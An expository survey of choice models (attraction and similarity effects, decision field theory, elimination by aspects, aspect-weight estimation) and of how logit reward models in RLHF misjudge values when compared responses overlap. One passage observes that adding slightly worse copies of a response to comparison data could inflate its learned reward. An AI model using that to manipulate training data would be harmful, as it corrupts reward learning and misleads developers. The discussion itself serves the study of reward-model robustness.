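Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that one option dominates another and not already having strong preferences. This fits their 1982 data, in which decoys that were worse on both attributes had less effect than the best-placed ones. They thought people found it harder to recognise such decoys as dominated. The reply could also explain the first gamble experiment, where people had to tell a 23 percent slice of a wheel from a 28 percent one. It is less convincing for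 a follow-up with 791 people, in which the decoy offered the same chance of winning as the risky gamble but a prize of 30 dollars instead of 33. The decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 21 to 37 percent when the chances were shown as numbers, but only from 34 to 35 percent when they were shown as wheels. People are also unlikely to have overlooked a much worse television picture that saved them 11 dollars.

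Recent work has found the effect outside the laboratory. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* analyses a large set of British wine purchases. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and favoured them more when they dominated more rivals. Frequent wine buyers showed much less of this bias. Sales records are harder to interpret than experiments, because a wine that dominates many others is usually also good value and would sell well even without decoys.

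The recent paper *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* suggests why results vary so much. The attraction effect grew with how well the manipulated feature predicted the outcome people cared about. On this account, people rely on a cue such as dominance when it is informative and learn to ignore it when it isn't. A novice who sees only two numbers per product has little else to use, but someone who has just tasted the drink can also judge by taste.

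The effect is therefore real but more limited than its reputation suggests. When options are presented as rows of numbers, it is strong enough to rule out elimination by aspects. The dispute is mostly about how many everyday choices take this form.

### How shifting attention and inhibition produce all three effects

A model that explains the attraction effect must also explain the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices away from the option it resembles. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) proposed a model that produces both, along with the compromise effect. The person's attention moves at random between attributes, as in elimination by aspects, but each moment of attention raises or lowers a running preference for every option instead of eliminating some. The person chooses the option with the highest preference when time runs out,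 or the first whose preference reaches a threshold.

At each moment, an option's valence is its value on the attribute the person is attending to, minus the average value of the other options on that attribute. Suppose car A has a quality of 3 and an economy of 1, and car B has a quality of 1 and an economy of 3. A new car S, similar to A, has a quality of 3.2 and an economy of 0.85.

| Attention on | Valence of A | Valence of S | Valence of B |
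|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.90 | 1.20 | −2.10 |
| Economy | −0.93 | −1.15 | 2.08 |

Preferences for A and S rise and fall together. Buyers choose one of them if quality happens to get more attention, and B if economy does, so S takes its buyers mainly from A. Using a slightly different near-copy of A, Roe and colleagues calculate that adding it lowers A's share from .55 to .30 and B's only from .45 to .40. This explanation is nearly the same as Tversky's, with "attends to quality" in place of "selects a quality aspect".

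The attraction effect needs inhibition, which means that preferences for similar options push against each other. With a decoy D on the menu instead of S, the rule for updating A's preference is

new P(A) = 0.94 × P(A) − 0.025 × P(D) − 0.001 × P(B) + A's valence

The 0.94 makes old preferences fade slowly. The coefficient for D is much larger than the one for B because D is closer to A. Now let D have a quality of 2.5 and an economy of 0.5, so that A dominates it. D usually compares badly, so its preference becomes negative, and subtracting a negative number raises A's preference. B is too far from D to get much of this boost. If each attribute has the person's attention 45 percent of the time, the average preferences settle at these levels:

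| Car | Average valence | Preference without inhibition | Preference with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.225 | 3.75 | 8.3 |
| B | 0.225 | 3.75 | 3.8 |
| D | −0.45 | −7.5 | −11.0 |

With inhibition, adding the decoy D raises the probability of choosing A from .50 to .69. The decoy has no effect when inhibition is removed, just as it has none in elimination by aspects.

The compromise effect also depends on inhibition, but in a different way. The middle car is close to both extremes, so it inhibits each of them and they inhibit it. Its average preference is no higher than theirs, but when its preference happens to be higher than one extreme's, it tends to be higher than the other's too. In one set of calculations, the two cars in any pair are equally likely to be chosen, but when all three are available, the middle car is chosen with probability .48 and the extremes with probabilities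 .27 and .25.

The model also predicts how the attraction effect turns into the similarity effect. Suppose the new car has slightly better quality than A but worse economy, and its maker gradually improves its economy. A's share against B alone is .55.

| New car's economy | A | B | New car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | .61 | .38 | .01 |
| 0.65 | .57 | .40 | .03 |
| 0.75 | .50 | .42 | .08 |
| 0.85 | .33 | .43 | .24 |

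A dominated newcomer helps A and a competitive one takes buyers from A, while B's share hardly changes. Joel Huber and Christopher Puto found this pattern in a 1983 experiment. Studies that mix the two kinds of newcomer will therefore underestimate the similarity effect, as Huber and colleagues warned.

These successes require the modeller to specify a value for each option on each attribute, attention probabilities, the amount of random noise, a rate of fading and the strength of inhibition between options. Roe and colleagues checked only the direction of the effects, because earlier experiments were too small for a quantitative test. But the model makes the risky prediction that hurrying people should weaken the attraction and compromise effects but not the similarity effect, because inhibition takes time to build up. Rieskamp and colleagues cite several experiments in which longer deliberation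 did strengthen violations of regularity.

### Two rival accumulator models

Marius Usher and James McClelland's leaky competing accumulator has the same random attention, fading preferences and competition between options. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) describe it as an account of both reaction times and brain activity during choice. Preferences in the model can't fall below zero, so a negative preference for a decoy can't strengthen the preference for a similar option. Usher and McClelland instead used loss aversion to explain the attraction effect.

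A simplified calculation with the same three cars illustrates how this works. Each car's score is the sum of its advantages over its rivals minus twice the sum of its disadvantages. With only two cars, A and B both score 2 − 4 = −2. When D arrives, A gains 1 because it is half a point better than D on both attributes. B gains 2.5 for economy but loses 2 × 1.5 = 3 for quality, so its score falls by 0.5. A now leads by −1 to −2.5. If disadvantages counted only once, A and B would still be tied. The same rule favours a middle car with 2 on each attribute, which scores −2 when compared with A and B, while A and B each score −3.

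The model attributes the context effects to loss aversion, a tendency that psychologists had already found in other decisions. But it assumes loss aversion without explaining it, and researchers usually have to simulate the choices because there is no simple formula for their probabilities.

*The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice* (Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, 2014) made the calculations easier. In this model, preference for each option grows at a steady rate during a choice, and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen. Randomness comes from starting points and rates that vary between choices. The rates depend on comparisons between pairs of options, with more weight on attributes where the two are close and different weights for advantages and disadvantages. The model covers judgments of size as well as consumer choices.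 However, it no longer explains the similarity effect by shifting attention, so it is further from Tversky's idea. Tsetsos, Chater and Usher object in *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal* that the model depends on a "fine balance" between two opposing factors, which small changes in the options can upset.

### Do the same people show all three effects?

All these models aim to produce the three effects with one set of parameters, which makes most sense if the same people show all three. Roe and colleagues found many combinations of noise and inhibition that produce all three. But strong inhibition increases the attraction effect and weakens the similarity effect, so people who show a stronger attraction effect should show a weaker similarity effect and a stronger compromise effect. Roe and colleagues cite supporting results that Douglas Wedell presented at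 a conference in 1993.

The assumption that the same person shows both the attraction and similarity effects is important, but the evidence for it is weak. If some people mostly show attraction and others mostly show similarity, a group can show both effects even though few of its members do. A single set of parameters fitted to the group would then describe an average that may not match any member. Testing the assumption requires many repeated choices from each person.

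### What remains of elimination by aspects

The model could account for this result if aspects depended on the menu. Suppose that when the thirsty car appears, car A gains the aspect "clearly better than something else here", with a weight of 16. A's probability then rises from 11/25 to 27/41, or .66, as in the experiment. But if any new option can create new aspects, the model no longer implies regularity or the multiplicative inequality. It could then fit almost anything, unless a separate theory specified when each aspect appears.

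It seems better to limit where elimination by aspects applies. Rieskamp and colleagues suggest that regularity will probably hold on menus without obviously deficient options, even if IIA still fails. The lottery experiment by McCausland and colleagues fits this suggestion, since none of its five main lotteries dominated another and very few people clearly violated random utility. On such menus, elimination by aspects can still describe how similar options compete, but the model remains doubtful when one option is a natural compromise.

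People may also still use elimination to shorten long menus. Roe and colleagues added a lower boundary to their model, so that an option drops out if its preference falls too far. In a simulation with twelve options, about eight had dropped out after the first two attributes. With two options, each had about a 90 percent chance of remaining after eleven attributes. This resembles what John Payne's apartment hunters did, but Roe and colleagues set the boundary separately for each menu size, so their simulation reproduces the switch from elimination to careful comparison without explaining why people switch.

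## Estimating aspects and weights from choices

To predict choices with elimination by aspects, a researcher needs a list of aspects and a weight for each one. If the list is known, finding the weights is an ordinary statistical problem. If it isn't, the researcher has to infer both the aspects and their weights from the choices, which is often impossible.

### Fitting weights to known aspects

Suppose 180 commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and 90 take each. Another 180 can also take a red bus, and of these, 80 take the car and 50 take each bus. Let the car's aspects have a total weight of 1, which sets the unit. The buses share the aspect "bus", with weight s, and each also has private aspects with total weight a. The probability of choosing the car is then 1/(1 + s + a) when one bus is available and 1/(1 + s + 2a) when both are.

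The likelihood of a pair of weights is the probability they give to all 360 choices together:

L(s, a) = [1/(1 + s + a)]^90 × [(s + a)/(1 + s + a)]^90 × [1/(1 + s + 2a)]^80 × [(s + 2a)/(2(1 + s + 2a))]^100

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Here they can be found by hand, because two weights are enough to match the car's share in both menus exactly. A car share of 1/2 requires s + a = 1, and a share of 80/180 requires s + 2a = 1.25, so a = 0.25 and s = 0.75. With these weights, the log-likelihood is −317.73.

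The logit rule is the special case s = 0, where a single number has to fit both menus. The best-fitting value is a = 0.79, which predicts car shares of 56 and 39 percent instead of the observed 50 and 44. The log-likelihood falls to −320.19. Twice this drop is 4.9, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84 for a conventional 5 percent test, so the data favour the extra weight, though not by much.

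Larger problems need a program that starts from a guess and adjusts the weights until the likelihood stops rising. Kohli and Jedidi point out that researchers can adapt existing logit software, because the probability of each sequence of eliminations is a product of logit formulas and an option's probability is a sum of these products. The log-likelihood of an ordinary logit has a single peak, but with sums of products there may be several, so it is safer to run the search from more than one starting guess.

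*Elimination-by-Aspects Models* (Wickelmaier, 2025) documents a free program for fitting these models to paired choices. The user lists each option's aspects, and the program estimates positive weights and tests the fit against a model that gives every pair its own probability. In one of its data sets, 192 people in Tübingen compared all 15 pairs of six drugs and judged which drug in each pair was more dangerous to their health. The example analysis starts with one private aspect per drug, which is the logit rule. It then adds an aspect shared by every drug except alcohol, and another shared by ecstasy, heroin and cocaine. Each model contains the one before, so likelihood tests can show whether an addition improves the fit, but not whether a better aspect was left out. The analysis uses eight of the 62 aspects possible with six drugs.

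Kohli and Jedidi also warn that an aspect with a tiny fitted weight may still matter, because at a late stage it is weighed only against the other aspects that can still separate the remaining options. For example, the private aspects of the two buses have little weight, but they alone determine which bus a commuter takes. To judge an aspect's importance, they suggest dropping it and seeing how far the likelihood falls. In a preference tree, a modeller can do this for "ground" by setting its weight to zero, which keeps both the train and the bus. Kohli and Jedidi think the test is impossible for such a tree, since removing "ground" would remove both options, but they in effect set its weight to zero when they compare their own travel tree with logit.

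### How many weights there could be

Without a list of aspects, any group of options might share one. There are 2^m − 2 possible groups of m options, excluding the empty group and the full set. A preference tree that splits in two at every fork has only 2m − 2 links.

| Options | Possible aspects | Links in a tree | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 18 | 45 |
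| 20 | 1,048,574 | 38 | 190 |

A researcher can start with every possible aspect and discard those that don't improve the fit, but this is practical only for short menus. Kohli and Jedidi cite a 2016 study by Bentley and Seetharaman that did it for five brands. For longer menus, Kohli and Jedidi recommend starting with a simple tree, adding levels, and then adding a few aspects that cut across the branches. Both methods produce unnamed aspects, so the researcher has to guess what each one is from the options that share it.

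### What choices can and cannot reveal

However many choices a researcher collects, they cannot be used to estimate the weight of an aspect that every option has, because that aspect cancels out of the choice probabilities on every menu. Nor can they determine the overall scale of the weights, because doubling all the weights leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Other gaps come from the choice of menus. Choices from the one-bus menu alone show that s + a = 1, but not how that total divides between "bus" and the private aspects. Choices from the two-bus menu alone show only that s + 2a = 1.25. Logit fits them perfectly, with s = 0 and a = 0.625, but so does s = 1.25 with a = 0, where the buses are exact copies and commuters split evenly between them. Both menus are needed to show that the ratio of car to blue-bus choices rises from 1 to 1.6 when the red bus arrives, which no single logit rule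 allows. This is why Kohli and Jedidi advise keeping a pair of options fixed and varying what accompanies them.

An added option also reveals overlap only if it shares more with one member of the fixed pair than with the other. If the researcher had added a bicycle that shares nothing with the car or the bus, elimination by aspects would keep the ratio of car to blue bus at 1, whatever the division between s and a.

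Three options are a special case, because even choices from all their menus don't fully determine the ratios of the weights. Six possible aspects give five such ratios, but *A theoretical note on the number of free parameters* (2013) confirms an earlier proof, by Batsell and colleagues, that the model has only four free parameters. For example, suppose a car, a blue bus and a red bus are each chosen half the time in every pair, and the car is chosen 40 percent of the time when all three are available. The two lists below both predict these choices.

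| Aspect | Weight in the first list | Weight in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared by both buses | 0.5 | 1 |
| Private to each bus | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared by the car and the blue bus (say, both leave early) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared by the car and the red bus (say, both run late) | 0 | 0.5 |

In one list the car shares no aspects with either bus, and in the other the aspects it shares with them make up two thirds of its weight. With four or more options the problem generally disappears, and the number of free parameters is 2^m − 3, as Tversky had said.

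The missing parameter has a useful side. Three options have five independent choice probabilities, and four parameters can't match five arbitrary numbers, so the model must impose an exact equation on them. It follows from eliminating the weights from the formulas for the pairs and the full menu. For the Lexus (L), the Infiniti (I) and the Ford (F), the pair probabilities of 1/3, 7/13 and 5/9 imply

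46 × P(L) + 13 × P(I) = 32 × P(F)

whatever aspects the cars have. Regularity and the multiplicative inequality only set limits on the three shares, so this is a sharper test. It needs precise estimates of the pair probabilities, though, and it vanishes when all three pairs are tied.

As with the record buyers, we can't tell from pooled choices whether individuals respond to shared aspects or differ in their tastes. Kohli and Jedidi suggest letting the weights differ between people or groups, but this helps only if the data include several choices by each person or other information about who resembles whom.

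### Inferring hidden aspects

Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006), in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, tried to infer the list of aspects from the choices. Their Bayesian method gives every possible list of aspects and weights a prior probability, then raises the probability of lists that predict the observed choices well. The prior has to allow any number of aspects without favouring endless lists.

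They used a prior called the Indian buffet process, named after a story about diners at a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The diners stand for options and the dishes for aspects. The first diner takes a random number of dishes, α on average. The nth diner takes each dish already tried with probability k/n, where k is the number of earlier diners who took it, and then adds α/n new dishes on average. Dishes that several diners have taken tend to attract more diners, so some aspects are shared by many options while others belong to only one. The order of the diners doesn't affect the probability of a given assignment of aspects to options.

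The method models choices between pairs with Restle's rule, plus a 1 percent chance that the person wasn't paying attention and picked at random. Without that allowance, one careless choice of Paris over Paris plus a bonus would rule out every list in which the plain trip has no advantage. Since no formula gives the final probabilities, a program samples lists. It repeatedly goes through the options and aspects, switching each aspect on or off with odds that depend on the prior and the data, and adjusting the weights. The program sometimes got stuck, so Görür and colleagues gave every option a permanent private aspect whose weight could shrink almost to zero.

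They first tested the program on simulated choices among trips to Paris and Rome, each with and without a small bonus, with 100 choices per pair. It correctly found one aspect shared by the Paris trips and another shared by the Rome trips, but it represented the bonus as two separate aspects of similar weight, one for each city. If the two cities have equal weights and the two bonus aspects do too, this list gives the same probabilities on every menu of these four trips as a list with a single shared bonus aspect. Choices among these trips therefore can't be used to tell the two lists apart. Adding a trip to London without a bonus would make the probabilities differ, but if the bonus is small, the difference would be too small to detect.

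The second test used Rumelhart and Greeno's celebrity data. Görür and colleagues hid one pair, fitted each model to the other 35, predicted the hidden pair, and repeated this for all 36. The table gives the average prediction loss (the negative log-likelihood), so lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always predict 50 percent | 17.57 |
| Logit | 4.66 |
| Elimination by aspects, 12 unknown aspects | 4.50 |
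| Elimination by aspects, 15 unknown aspects | 4.31 |
| Tree with one shared aspect per profession | 3.95 |
| Unlimited unknown aspects | 3.92 |
| The observed percentages themselves | 2.89 |

The unlimited model predicted as well as the tree without any information about the celebrities' professions. Its gain over logit is modest. Logit covers 88 percent of the distance from guessing to the observed percentages, and the unlimited model covers 93 percent. Much of logit's remaining loss comes from a few pairs it predicts very badly.

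The program recovered the aspects poorly. It typically used between 30 and 50 of them, where the tree has 12, and the three professions were not among them. Nine celebrities allow 510 possible aspects, and 36 percentages can't determine which ones are real. Görür and colleagues accept this and say they aim to infer choice probabilities, not the true features. Their method is therefore good for predicting choices when nobody knows the aspects, but it reveals little about why people made those choices.

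In *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, Kurt Miller, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Jordan reduce the ambiguity by supplying a tree in advance. Each aspect starts switched off at the root and may switch on along any branch, with a probability that grows with the branch's length. Every option below that point then has the aspect. Options that are close together on the tree therefore tend to share aspects, but an aspect can still depart from the tree's grouping by switching on in two separate places. In the tree they used for nine simulated personalities, people in the same profession share nine tenths of the path from the root. If an aspect belongs to 30 percent of people on average and one athlete has it, another athlete has it with probability .92, while the probability for a politician stays at .30. If all the branches meet at the root, the method is the same as the ordinary Indian buffet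 process.

They simulated 15 sets of aspects from this tree and generated between 1 and 1,000 choices per pair. The prior with the correct tree predicted hidden pairs best at every sample size except 1,000, where all the priors did about equally well. A tree with the right groups but weaker links within them did better than no tree but worse than the correct one. In their detailed example, the prior with the correct tree recovered nearly the right aspects, and revealed the three groups from a single choice per pair. The ordinary buffet prior needed more than 100 choices per pair, or over 3,600 in all.

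These results show how much a good tree helps, but the comparison favored the method. The simulated choices came from the same tree that the method used, and none of the trees had the wrong groups. Miller and colleagues did not test the method on choices by real people, who might group the celebrities by nationality instead.

### The cost of computing

Even with known weights, choice probabilities under elimination by aspects can be slow to calculate. The recursive formula may have to go through every smaller menu, about a thousand for ten options and about a million for twenty. If the list of aspects is short, most of these menus never arise. A preference tree avoids the problem because the probabilities can be calculated one fork at a time.

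Searching for unknown aspects requires more computation. When Görür and colleagues' program tests new private aspects for an option, it evaluates all 32 combinations of up to five aspects, and each further aspect would double the work. The tree in Miller and colleagues' version adds only a little to the running time.

Tree models can still be difficult to estimate, judging by their close relative, the nested logit. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) shows that estimating the utilities is a convex problem once the nest parameters are fixed, so any local optimum is also a global one. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) gives a method that is guaranteed to find the best nest parameters too, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of nest parameters to be estimated. If that number is fixed, the time grows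 only polynomially with the number of observations and options.

Choosing which options to offer can be harder than predicting choices among them. Tomlinson and Benson consider a seller who wants as many customers as possible to prefer a target option to its rivals already on sale, and who can add any of several further options. Under logit, additions never change the order of the existing options, so it doesn't matter which ones the seller adds. Under elimination by aspects, if each further option overlaps with either the target or its rivals but not both, the seller should add all those that overlap with the rivals.

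When candidates overlap with both, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Tomlinson and Benson prove this with only two customers and two original options. In their construction, each candidate has a number. The first customer keeps preferring the target only if the added candidates' numbers total at most t, and the second starts to prefer it only if they total at least t. The seller must therefore find candidates whose numbers total exactly t, which is a well-known hard problem. Finding additions that bring two customers' choice probabilities as close together as possible is NP-hard even under logit.

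### Learning menu effects without aspects

Some machine learning models skip aspects and learn directly how options affect one another. In the context-dependent model that Tomlinson and Benson describe, each option on the menu adjusts the utility of every other, and an ordinary logit on the adjusted utilities gives the choice probabilities. For example, filet mignon might lower a diner's utility for ribeye without changing the utility for fish. Twenty options require 380 adjustments, far fewer than a million aspects. Adjustments can also be positive, so the model can fit the attraction effect, which elimination by aspects rules out.

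Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, used this model and a related one to predict rankings of sushi, election candidates, racing drivers and search results. They treated a ranking as a series of choices, first from all the options, then from those left, and so on. Both models predicted new rankings better than repeated logit did, but the advantage came in the later places, and they did about the same as logit for the top place. One would expect this if the first choice is nearly always from the same full menu, which logit can fit on its own, while the later menus vary.

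Rankings could also supply varied menus for elimination by aspects. But *Choosing to Rank* treats the successive choices as independent in its calculation. If a person keeps one order of aspects in mind while ranking, as Tversky's "state of mind" implies, the choices are dependent, and the likelihood would have to cover the ranking as a whole.

The two approaches differ most in what they predict for a new option. The context-dependent model fits the commuters' choices perfectly if all three vehicles have equal utility and each bus exerts a pull of −0.47 on the other, since exp(−0.47) is 50/80. It provides no basis for predicting the effect of a green bus without data on choices that include one. If the modeller assumes the same pull between every pair of buses, adding the green bus means that two pulls act on each bus, and the car's predicted share rises from 44 to 46 percent. Elimination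 by aspects predicts that the car's share will fall to 40 percent, given only that the green bus has the aspect "bus" and private aspects like the others'.

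## What a value learner infers when choices depend on overlap

A value learner fits a model, usually the logit rule, to people's choices to find out what they want, whereas a researcher who fits weights to commuters' choices wants to predict more choices. If people's choices depend on what the options share, the learner can fit those choices fairly well and still get the values wrong, including their order.

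### Inverting an observation model

To invert an observation model, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about the person's values by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Many learners leave out the priors and report the values that make the choices most probable.

Suppose someone chooses between an answer and the same answer with a small improvement. Under one hypothesis the improvement adds 3 to the answer's utility, and under the other it adds 0.1. The logit rule gives the improved answer a 95 percent chance of being chosen under the first hypothesis and a 52.5 percent chance under the second. Each time the person picks it, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are multiplied by 1.8, so ten such choices multiply them by almost 400. Under Restle's rule with a 5 percent rate of slips, the person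 picks the improved answer 95 percent of the time however small the improvement is, so the same ten choices leave the odds unchanged.

Designers use the logit formula for many kinds of behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set, where the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they chose by this formula, hurt inference far more than the person's irrationality did when the learner knew the type of irrationality. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward is not much better.

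### Reward models trained on pairs

In RLHF, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. A neural network called the reward model gives each response a number r, and the logit rule turns the difference into a probability:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the loser. A second stage tunes the chatbot towards responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, merges the two stages but keeps the logit rule.

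If each response's reward can be set independently, the fit settles when the model predicts the right total number of wins for each response. If every pair is compared equally often, the rewards therefore rank the responses by average win rate. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang relate this to the Borda count in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. In this ranking, a win over a nearly identical response counts as much as a win over a completely different one.

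### A small improvement that looks large

Answers A and B each have unique aspects with a total weight of 10. Answer A+ is A with an improvement worth 1. Under Restle's rule, A ties with B, and A+ beats B with probability 11/21, or 52.4 percent. A+ should always beat A, but people make mistakes, so we assume it wins 95 percent of the time.

A logit learner with equal data on the three pairs fits rewards of about 0.74 for A+, 0 for B and −0.63 for A.

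| Pair | Observed | Fitted logit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 80% |
| A+ over B | 52.4% | 68% |
| A over B | 50% | 35% |

Adding up each option's expected wins checks the fit. A+ wins 0.95 + 0.524 = 1.47 of its two comparisons on average, and the fitted probabilities of 0.80 and 0.68 give about the same total. A wins 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, which equals the fitted total of 0.20 + 0.35. B's total must then match as well, because the three totals always sum to 3.

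If we also assume that the weights measure how good the answers are, A and B are equally good and A+ is slightly better than both. The learner instead assigns A a much lower value than B. The choice between A+ and A is easy because they differ in only one respect, but the logit rule can explain a lopsided choice only by a large difference in value. The learner therefore assigns A+ a much higher value than A, with B in between. If A and B had equal values, A+ would have the same chance of being chosen over each, and the best compromise, 74 percent, fits the data worse.

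The learner could give A a lower reward than B even if A were much better. If A's own aspects weighed 18 instead of 10, people would choose A over B 64 percent of the time, but B would still have slightly more wins in total and so a higher reward. More data on the easy pair, A+ and A, makes the error worse. With A's weight back at 10, if nearly all the comparisons were between A+ and A and the rest were divided equally between the other two pairs, the learner would predict that people choose A+ over B 82 percent of the time and A over B 20 percent of the time.

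The learned rewards show an attraction effect even though the person's choices don't. From data on A+ and B alone, the learner would correctly predict that the person chooses A+ over B 52 percent of the time. When the data also include A, an inferior version of A+, that prediction rises to 68 percent. Anyone who can add responses to the data could therefore raise a favoured response's reward by adding slightly worse copies of it.

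A chatbot tuned on such rewards could make bad trades. Suppose some of the data compare answers before and after a minor correction worth 1, and the rest compare unrelated answers worth 14 and 10. People choose the corrected answer 95 percent of the time and the better of two unrelated answers 58 percent of the time. A learner can fit both figures exactly with reward differences of 2.94 and 0.34. If a network applies these differences to new answers, the chatbot will give up an advantage worth 4 to gain a correction worth 1.

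### Easy pairs and hard pairs

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies the same problem when attention, rather than overlap, causes it. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal the difference in value times a multiplier for how much attention the comparison gets, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. In the example above, the difference in value between A+ and each of the other answers is 1, but the multiplier would be 2.94 against A and 0.095 against B. The mathematics is the same whether the multiplier reflects attention or overlap.

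Xing proves that a logit model can fit a set of pair probabilities exactly only if the log odds around every cycle add up to zero. Around the cycle from A+ to A to B and back to A+, they add up to 2.94 + 0 − 0.10 = 2.85 (with rounding), so no set of rewards fits. Xing also shows that the fit can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. For example, the best of three answers might beat each of the others 60 percent of the time, while the second best beats the worst 88 percent of the time. The logit learner then gives the second-best answer the highest reward.

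More data on the same pairs would not help the learner tell a valuable difference from an obvious one. If the multipliers are unrestricted, any set of values that ranks the more popular answer higher in each pair fits the choices equally well. The learner needs other information, such as a list of shared aspects.

Xing tested the cycle condition with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with few votes, the data covered 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could fit was 4.2 percent of the total, against an average of 2.5 percent in data simulated from the best logit model. A share this large would appear less than one time in a hundred if the logit model were right, so the model is wrong for these votes, but not by much. The evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win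 for each model, and Xing notes that pooling voters and prompts can also produce cycles. The test is also weak evidence about near-copies, because it compares whole language models over many prompts, not single answers that differ by one correction.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, taking an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times can therefore help a learner estimate the size of a difference, but they could mislead it when options overlap. Shubatt and Yang found that people also decide faster when one option is better in nearly every respect, even if the difference in value is the same. A learner would therefore treat a quick choice of A+ over A as further evidence of a large improvement.

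### Can a small modelling error do great harm?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct observation model guarantees nearly correct rewards. They study learners that observe people's actions and select the reward parameters that make those actions most probable. They measure the modelling error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

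Hong and colleagues first show that when actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. They construct this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, so they consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their second result bounds the error in the inferred reward under an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter moves steadily in one direction, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the average modelling error. Hong and colleagues also report that small modelling errors did not cause large reward errors in grid worlds and a lunar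 landing game, with both simulated biases and real human demonstrations.

This guarantee doesn't cover a person who follows Restle's rule, if the reward parameters are the aspect weights. As A+ gains weight, the logarithm of B's chance of beating it falls by less with each extra unit, so the curve bends upwards. The modelling error in the example isn't small either. Any logit model that values A and B equally must give A+ the same chance against both, but the true chances are 95 percent against A and 52 percent against B.

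### Near-copies in comparison data

Procaccia and colleagues consider near-copies that people value almost equally, such as two responses that differ by a synonym. They assume that annotators have different tastes but each follows the logit rule. A reward model should give nearly the same rewards after someone adds a near-copy to the data. They prove that the standard method, which adds a small penalty for large rewards, doesn't guarantee this.

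The reason is again the average win rate. Suppose annotators compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. They prefer romance to art 65 percent of the time, romance to food 55 percent and art to food 80 percent. Romance has the highest total win rate, 1.20 to art's 1.15. If the data also include an exact copy of the food description, art leads by 1.95 to 1.75. Preferences are the same, but art's strongest result is against food, and that result now counts twice. If a single logit model described everyone's choices, adding the copy would not reverse the ranking.

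*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* reports a simulation in which the language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. They don't claim that such copies are common in real data. In a related simulation, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that a system trained on two options almost always produced the majority's choice. When the data included a third option, the system almost always produced the other original option.

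To correct for near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. They count each comparison in proportion to the product of the weights of its two responses, so a group of near-copies has about as much influence as one response. They prove that adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards under this weighting, and the rewards stayed roughly the same in the simulation.

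The proof assumes that similar responses have similar rewards, which under the logit rule means that people choose between them almost at random. But people choose A+ over A 95 percent of the time, even though the two are similar. If A+ and A have a weight of 1/4 each and B has 1/2, the comparison between A+ and A counts half as much as each of the others. The fitted rewards become 0.55 for A+, 0 for B and −0.45 for A. The error shrinks, but the learner still predicts that people choose A over B only 39 percent of the time.

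### Near-copies on larger menus

Asking people to choose among more than two responses creates another problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which 60 percent of people like one kind of message, 40 percent like another, and nobody cares which message of their preferred kind they get. If a menu has two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the two popular messages get 30 percent of choices each and the other gets 40 percent. A logit learner trained on these choices gives the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one message of each kind, it would correctly rank the popular kind higher. One person would produce the same data if they eliminated by aspects, with weights of 6 and 4 on the two kinds, and chose randomly between ties.

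A learner that has one reward for each kind of message favours the kind whose share of choices on mixed menus exceeds its share of the messages. A mixed pair has one message of each kind, so the learner favours the more popular kind. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, the language model that wrote the messages produced the popular kind 80 percent of the time. On mixed menus of four, that kind made up 66 percent of the messages but got only 60 percent of the choices. After tuning, the model produced almost only the less popular kind. Direct preference optimization failed in the same way.

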